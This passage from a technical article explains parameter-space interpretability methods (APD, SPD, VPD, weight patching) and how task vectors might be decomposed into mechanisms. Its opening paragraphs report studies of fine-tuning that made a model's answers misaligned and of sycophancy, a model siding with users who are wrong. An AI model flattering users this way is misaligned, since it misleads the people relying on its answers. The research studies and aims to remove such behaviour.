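Subtracting a trait's direction from a model's activations during training can even strengthen the trait. When Drake and Eberstadt fully fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on bad medical advice, about 24% of its answers were misaligned. Subtracting the persona direction during training raised this to about 50% in three separate runs, whereas subtracting random directions left it at or below its original level. Their explanation is that training adjusts the weights to add back what is subtracted at every step, and this addition remains once the subtraction stops. Nadaf's projection sets the persona component to zero however large it becomes,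 so the weights cannot compensate by adding more of it.

Sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user who is wrong, may be closer to having a direction in the weights themselves. The abstract of Noël's *Sycophancy Is Often a Single-Layer Phenomenon* reports that in ten of eleven open models, sycophancy depended on the leading singular directions of a single weight matrix. Shrinking the strongest of these directions steadily reduced how often the model sided with the user, and enlarging it did the opposite. This edit changes the matrix W to W + t·uvᵀ, where *u* and *v* are the direction's output and input vectors, so varying the strength *t* traces a straight line in weight space. Moving along this line also changes the layer's response to every other input with a component along *v*. For a matrix's strongest direction, those inputs may make up a large share of ordinary text.

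## Can one network's weights be split into directions that each do one job?

A task vector is the difference between two models, but the weights of a single network also form a vector, and researchers can try to write it as a sum of simpler ones:

$$\theta=P_1+P_2+\dots+P_C$$

Each component P_c has an entry for every weight in the network, although most entries may be zero. Ideally, each component would be a mechanism, a part of the network's computation that does one job. Subtracting it would stop that job and leave the rest of the network working.

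There are infinitely many ways to write a vector as a sum, so researchers need a rule for choosing one. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, start from the idea that a network doesn't use all its mechanisms on every input. Their example is a network that has stored the fact that the sky is blue. The weights that hold this fact may be spread over several layers, but together they form one vector. Removing that vector should change the output only when the network needs the fact.

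A network small enough to check by hand shows what such a split could look like:

$$f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}Wx),\qquad W=\begin{pmatrix}1&-\tfrac12&-\tfrac12\\[2pt]0&\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}&-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\end{pmatrix}$$

The network compresses three inputs into two hidden values, then reconstructs the inputs from them, correctly if only one is on at a time. For the input (1, 0, 0), the hidden values are (1, 0), multiplying by Wᵀ gives (1, −½, −½), and the ReLU turns this into (1, 0, 0). When only the first input is on, shrinking the second and third columns of W by any amount, or setting them to zero, leaves the output unchanged. The natural components are therefore three matrices, each with one column of W and zeros elsewhere.

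### Why singular vectors are not enough

Singular value decomposition (SVD) is a common way to split a weight matrix. It writes W as

$$W=\sigma_1u_1v_1^{\top}+\sigma_2u_2v_2^{\top}+\dots$$

Each term in a weight matrix's singular value decomposition is a rank-1 matrix, like a rank-1 LoRA update. It outputs the vector u in proportion to how strongly the input matches the pattern v, and the singular value σ scales the result. The u vectors are perpendicular to each other, and so are the v vectors.

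Braun and colleagues point out that SVD can't produce more terms than the rank of the matrix. The matrix above has rank 2, so SVD can't recover its three columns. One valid SVD splits W into its two rows. The first input then uses only the first row, but the second and third inputs each use both. Because the two rows have the same length, rotating the hidden values gives other splits that are equally valid SVDs.

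Noël's results on sycophancy suggest that singular vectors can still correspond to a behaviour. SVD is also quick and needs no data. But it ranks directions by how strongly the matrix stretches them, regardless of which inputs the network receives or what later layers do with the result.

### Attribution-based parameter decomposition

Braun and colleagues' method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), keeps the original network fixed and trains the components with three losses. The faithfulness loss is the mean squared difference between the network's weights and the sum of the components. The minimality loss is

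$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{minimality}}=D\Big(f(x;\theta),\;f\big(x;\textstyle\sum_{c\in S(x)}P_c\big)\Big)$$

where S(x) is a small set of components chosen for the input x and D measures the difference between two outputs. A few components must therefore reproduce what the whole network does.

To choose the set, APD estimates how much each component matters for each input. It can't try every combination, because 100 components have about 10³⁰ of them, so it uses the same first-order formula as the linear account of task vectors. Removing P_c changes the output by roughly P_c·∇f(x; θ) in magnitude, and this estimate is the component's attribution. APD computes attributions for a batch of inputs and keeps a fixed number of the highest across the batch, so some inputs can use more components than others.

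The simplicity loss raises each singular value of the active components' matrices to a power p between 0 and 1, then adds up the results. This favours low-rank matrices. With p = ½, a matrix with singular values 1 and 1 has a penalty of 2, while one whose only nonzero singular value is √2 has a penalty of about 1.19, although the squared entries of each matrix sum to 2.

Braun and colleagues tested APD on three toy networks. The first was a larger version of the three-input example, built in two sizes, with 5 inputs compressed into 2 hidden values and 40 into 10. The components pointed almost exactly along the columns of the weight matrix, with average cosines of 0.998 and 0.996, but they were about 11% and 6% too short. Training on the smaller network was so brittle that they had to change how they computed attributions.

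The second network had 50 hidden units and learned 100 functions, each of which turned an input xᵢ into xᵢ + ReLU(xᵢ), so most units helped with several functions. APD started with 130 components, because some drop out during training, and found one for each function. The researchers then removed half of the components at a time. The error rose a lot if they removed the components for the inputs that were on, but little otherwise. Some components also helped compute a second function, so removing them could damage an apparently unrelated output.

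In the third network, the 50 hidden units were in two layers of 25. APD found components that spanned both layers, which applying SVD to each matrix separately could not do. More of these components mixed two functions than in the one-layer network.

### Removing components at random

Every APD component is as large as the network, so 100 components take as much memory as 100 copies of the network. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) reduces the memory needed by splitting each weight matrix into rank-1 pieces called subcomponents. A matrix can have more subcomponents than its rank, and researchers can later group those that act together into larger components.

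Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD) also replaces attributions with direct tests. A small extra network predicts each subcomponent's causal importance g, a number from 0 to 1, for each input. At every training step, SPD multiplies each subcomponent by a random number between g and 1, and trains the resulting network to match the original network's output. A subcomponent with a g of 1 therefore stays at full strength, while one with a g of 0 can have any strength from zero to full. Another loss pushes every g towards 0, so a subcomponent should keep a high g only on inputs where removing it would change the output.

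Components can add up to the original weights and still be meaningless. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) describes a decomposition with a separate component for every training example. Each component reproduces the network's output on its own example, and one extra component makes the total equal the original weights. This decomposition is only a lookup table, but it would pass a test that switched on one component at a time. Removing random amounts of the other components exposes it, because they stay partly on and distort the output.

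A successful decomposition resembles weight disentanglement inside a single network. If one set of components explains the network's behaviour on one input and another set explains it on a second input, the two sets together should explain it on both.

SPD recovered the columns in the first toy network with average cosines of 1.000 and lengths within about 1% of the true ones. It also decomposed a three-layer version of the third network, which had been difficult to decompose with APD. However, Bushnaq and colleagues found that results for the multi-layer networks depended on the random seed.

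*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) describes another successor, Local Loss Landscape Decomposition. It also learns directions in weight space, only a few of which are active on each input, but it uses them to reconstruct each example's gradient instead of the weights.

### A whole language model

The 2026 study extended the approach to a complete language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. Its method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), adds an optimiser that searches for the most damaging way to remove supposedly unimportant subcomponents. Without this search, a decomposition could do well when subcomponents are removed at random but still fail badly when the removals are carefully chosen.

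Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed all 24 weight matrices in the model's layers, but not those that convert tokens to and from vectors. About 10,000 subcomponents remained in use, and an average of 205 were active on each token. The table shows how well the decomposed model predicted text. The last column gives the share of its training compute that the original model had used when it reached the same loss.

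| Subcomponents in use | Loss | Equivalent training compute (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100 |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82.4 |
| All, with unimportant ones at random strengths | 2.84 | 26.9 |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8 |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0 |

The active subcomponents alone give a perplexity of about 19, compared with 15 for the original model. They account for much of what the model does, but the part they miss took most of its training to learn.

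Many subcomponents have recognisable roles. In the second layer's attention matrices, one responds to the word "it", another to conjunctions such as "and" and "but", and another to words about position in time. To measure this more systematically, the researchers showed a language model several texts that activated a subcomponent and one that didn't, and asked it to pick the odd one out. When they ignored importance values below 0.1, VPD scored about as well as standard transcoders, which are separately trained networks that imitate a layer using many units, only a few of which are active at once. This test shows that the texts have something in common, but not that the subcomponent does the job described by its label.

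Removing subcomponents gives better evidence. After the text "< u , v", the model gave a closing ">" a probability of 0.547. This fell to 0.158 without one subcomponent, 0.243 without another, and 0.046 without both. The model then favoured other symbols, such as ")", so these two subcomponents seem to help choose the right kind of bracket.

The researchers also manually edited a subcomponent that responds to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", replacing the vector it writes with one that favours the letter "o". The edited model tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces. LoRA updates trained on 10 examples caused less unwanted change in the surrounding text than the manual edit, but more in text elsewhere. With 947 examples, LoRA did better than the manual edit on both measures. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that they picked an easy case, because the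 model had several subcomponents that responded almost only to emoticons.

### Copying weights to find where a behaviour is stored

In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) start with a base model and a version fine-tuned to follow instructions. They copy the weights of one attention head or hidden unit from the fine-tuned model into the base model and measure how much of the instruction-following behaviour appears. In effect, they divide a task vector by location and add one piece at a time.

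Judging whole replies would be unreliable, so they use an activation direction v, the average difference between the fine-tuned model's activations with and without an instruction. For each component c, the score is

$$E(c)=\mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{F(\text{base with }c\text{ copied},x)-F(\text{base},x)}{F(\text{fine-tuned},x)-F(\text{base},x)}\right]$$

where F measures how similar a model's activations are to v. If F is 0.2 for the base and 0.7 for the fine-tuned model, a copied head that raises it to 0.3 has restored a fifth of the difference. Testing every hidden unit this way would take too long, so Sun and colleagues screen them with a first-order approximation.

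Copying weights can distinguish the components that produce a behaviour from those that only pass it on. Copying activations might make a late layer seem important because its activations already contain signals from earlier layers. Sun and colleagues report that early components helped create the instruction signal, attention heads in middle layers gathered and routed it, and later components turned it into a response. They also used the scores to decide how much of each component to take from each model when merging, and report that this gave the best average performance of the methods they compared.

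The scores need not add up to 1, because weight changes interact. Suppose fine-tuning raises both weights in the network f(x) = w₂·w₁·x from 1 to 2. Copying either weight alone restores a third of the difference in output, and the remaining third appears only when both are copied. The method also can't divide a head or unit that does several jobs, or identify one mechanism spread across many heads, because the architecture determines which pieces it copies.

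### How much depends on the method's settings?

In the second toy network, APD split the output matrix into about 100 components, roughly one per function, while SPD found a single rank-50 component that the network uses on every input. Bushnaq and colleagues think APD's split was wrong because the number of active components was poorly chosen. However, SPD also split the matrix into about one piece per function when they set the penalty on causal importance too high.

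In that case, the high penalty also made the subcomponents worse at reproducing the network's output, which was a warning sign. With a language model, nobody knows the correct subcomponents in advance, and some reconstruction error is normal. Bushnaq and colleagues list six settings that usually need adjusting for each new model, three of them extensively.

Even a correct decomposition may not identify individual directions. The rank-50 component consists of 50 rank-1 subcomponents that always act together. Many other sets of 50 would have the same sum, so only the component as a whole has a clear role.

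VPD avoids a common kind of arbitrariness, in which the number of parts a method uses depends on the number available. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available subcomponents from half to four times the original, VPD used between 6,500 and 7,000 of them, by a count made specifically for this comparison. Transcoders, by contrast, used nearly every unit they received and divided broad features into narrower ones. The stable count is encouraging, but two runs could use the same number of subcomponents and still divide the weights differently.

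The decomposition also fails when a search for harmful removals runs long enough. The damage, measured by KL divergence, which is zero when two models give the same probabilities, was 0.83 after 20 steps of the search and 40.2 after 320. By the usual definition, a model that gave all 50,277 tokens equal probability would score at most 10.8.

Requiring a decomposition to resist such searches completely may be too strict. Suppose 100 inactive subcomponents each add a little noise to the output, half of them +0.01 and half −0.01. Together they cancel, but removing only the negative ones leaves a total of +0.5. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that a decomposition should withstand the removals people are likely to make in practice, but say they don't know how much resistance this requires.

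The other obstacle is the amount of compute required. Judging by its dimensions, the network that predicts causal importance has about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the language model it helps to explain. Llama-3.1-8B is about 120 times larger than that language model. Earlier researchers applied SPD to one layer of the smallest GPT-2, but decomposing only part of a model leaves out mechanisms that span its other layers.

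### Is a mechanism a concept?

Braun and colleagues describe components as steps in a network's algorithm, which they distinguish from representations of properties of the input. Some steps, such as the subcomponent for "it" and those for emoticons, happen to match a property that people have a name for.

Other subcomponents do a clear job but don't correspond to a recognizable concept. In the language model's second layer, two subcomponents work together to direct attention to the most recent tokens. They are active on 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens, whatever the text is about. Moving the weights along them wouldn't strengthen or weaken any quality a reader would name in the text.

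A single named behaviour may also need many mechanisms. A set of 14 subcomponents was enough to predict the closing bracket when all the others were off, but it failed when an adversary could switch some of the others back on. For a similar prediction, a set chosen to withstand the adversary contained 162 subcomponents. Politeness affects word choice, sentence structure and what to leave out, so it probably involves at least as many.

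The concept claim requires gradual control, but causal importance only indicates whether the network needs a subcomponent on a given input. Nothing in the training losses requires a necessary subcomponent to have half its effect at half strength. Decomposing one network also doesn't show that one of its components would have the same effect if added to another network.

### Taking a task vector apart

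Parameter decomposition could nevertheless help to determine what a politeness vector contains. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest applying VPD to the weight difference from fine-tuning. The base checkpoint would stay fixed while the method splits the task vector τ into components:

$$\theta_{\text{base}}+\sum_c m_c(x)\,P_c,\qquad \sum_cP_c=\tau$$

Here m_c(x) is the strength of component c on input x. The politeness vector is a single component if polite replies on every subject depend on the same group of subcomponents, and those subcomponents act only together. It is a mixture if one group matters for polite wording, another for questions about refunds, and a third when the user says something false.

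The rank of an update does not show how many jobs it does. A rank-16 update needs at least 16 rank-1 subcomponents, but they could all belong to one mechanism. Even a rank-1 update could do two jobs. In some VPD decompositions, Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of subcomponents that did one thing when the input matched their pattern and something unrelated when it matched the opposite pattern. A rank-1 politeness update might soften refusals for some inputs and add talk of refunds for others.

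The choice of prompts matters as much as the method. If the prompts don't include courteous disagreement and blunt agreement, the subcomponents for courtesy and deference will always be active together, and the analysis will group them as one.

Researchers could also decompose the base checkpoint first, then express the task vector in terms of the checkpoint's subcomponents. This would distinguish changes that strengthen existing mechanisms from changes that add new ones, and so could test Drake and Eberstadt's suggestion that low-rank fine-tuning mainly strengthens a persona the model already has.

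The decisive test of a decomposition is to remove its components. If subtracting the component thought to encode deference makes the model correct false statements more often, while human raters find it just as courteous, then the original task vector mixed deference with courtesy. The researcher should compare this result with the effect of removing a random part of the task vector that has the same length as the component, and should repeat the decomposition from several random seeds to check that the same component appears.
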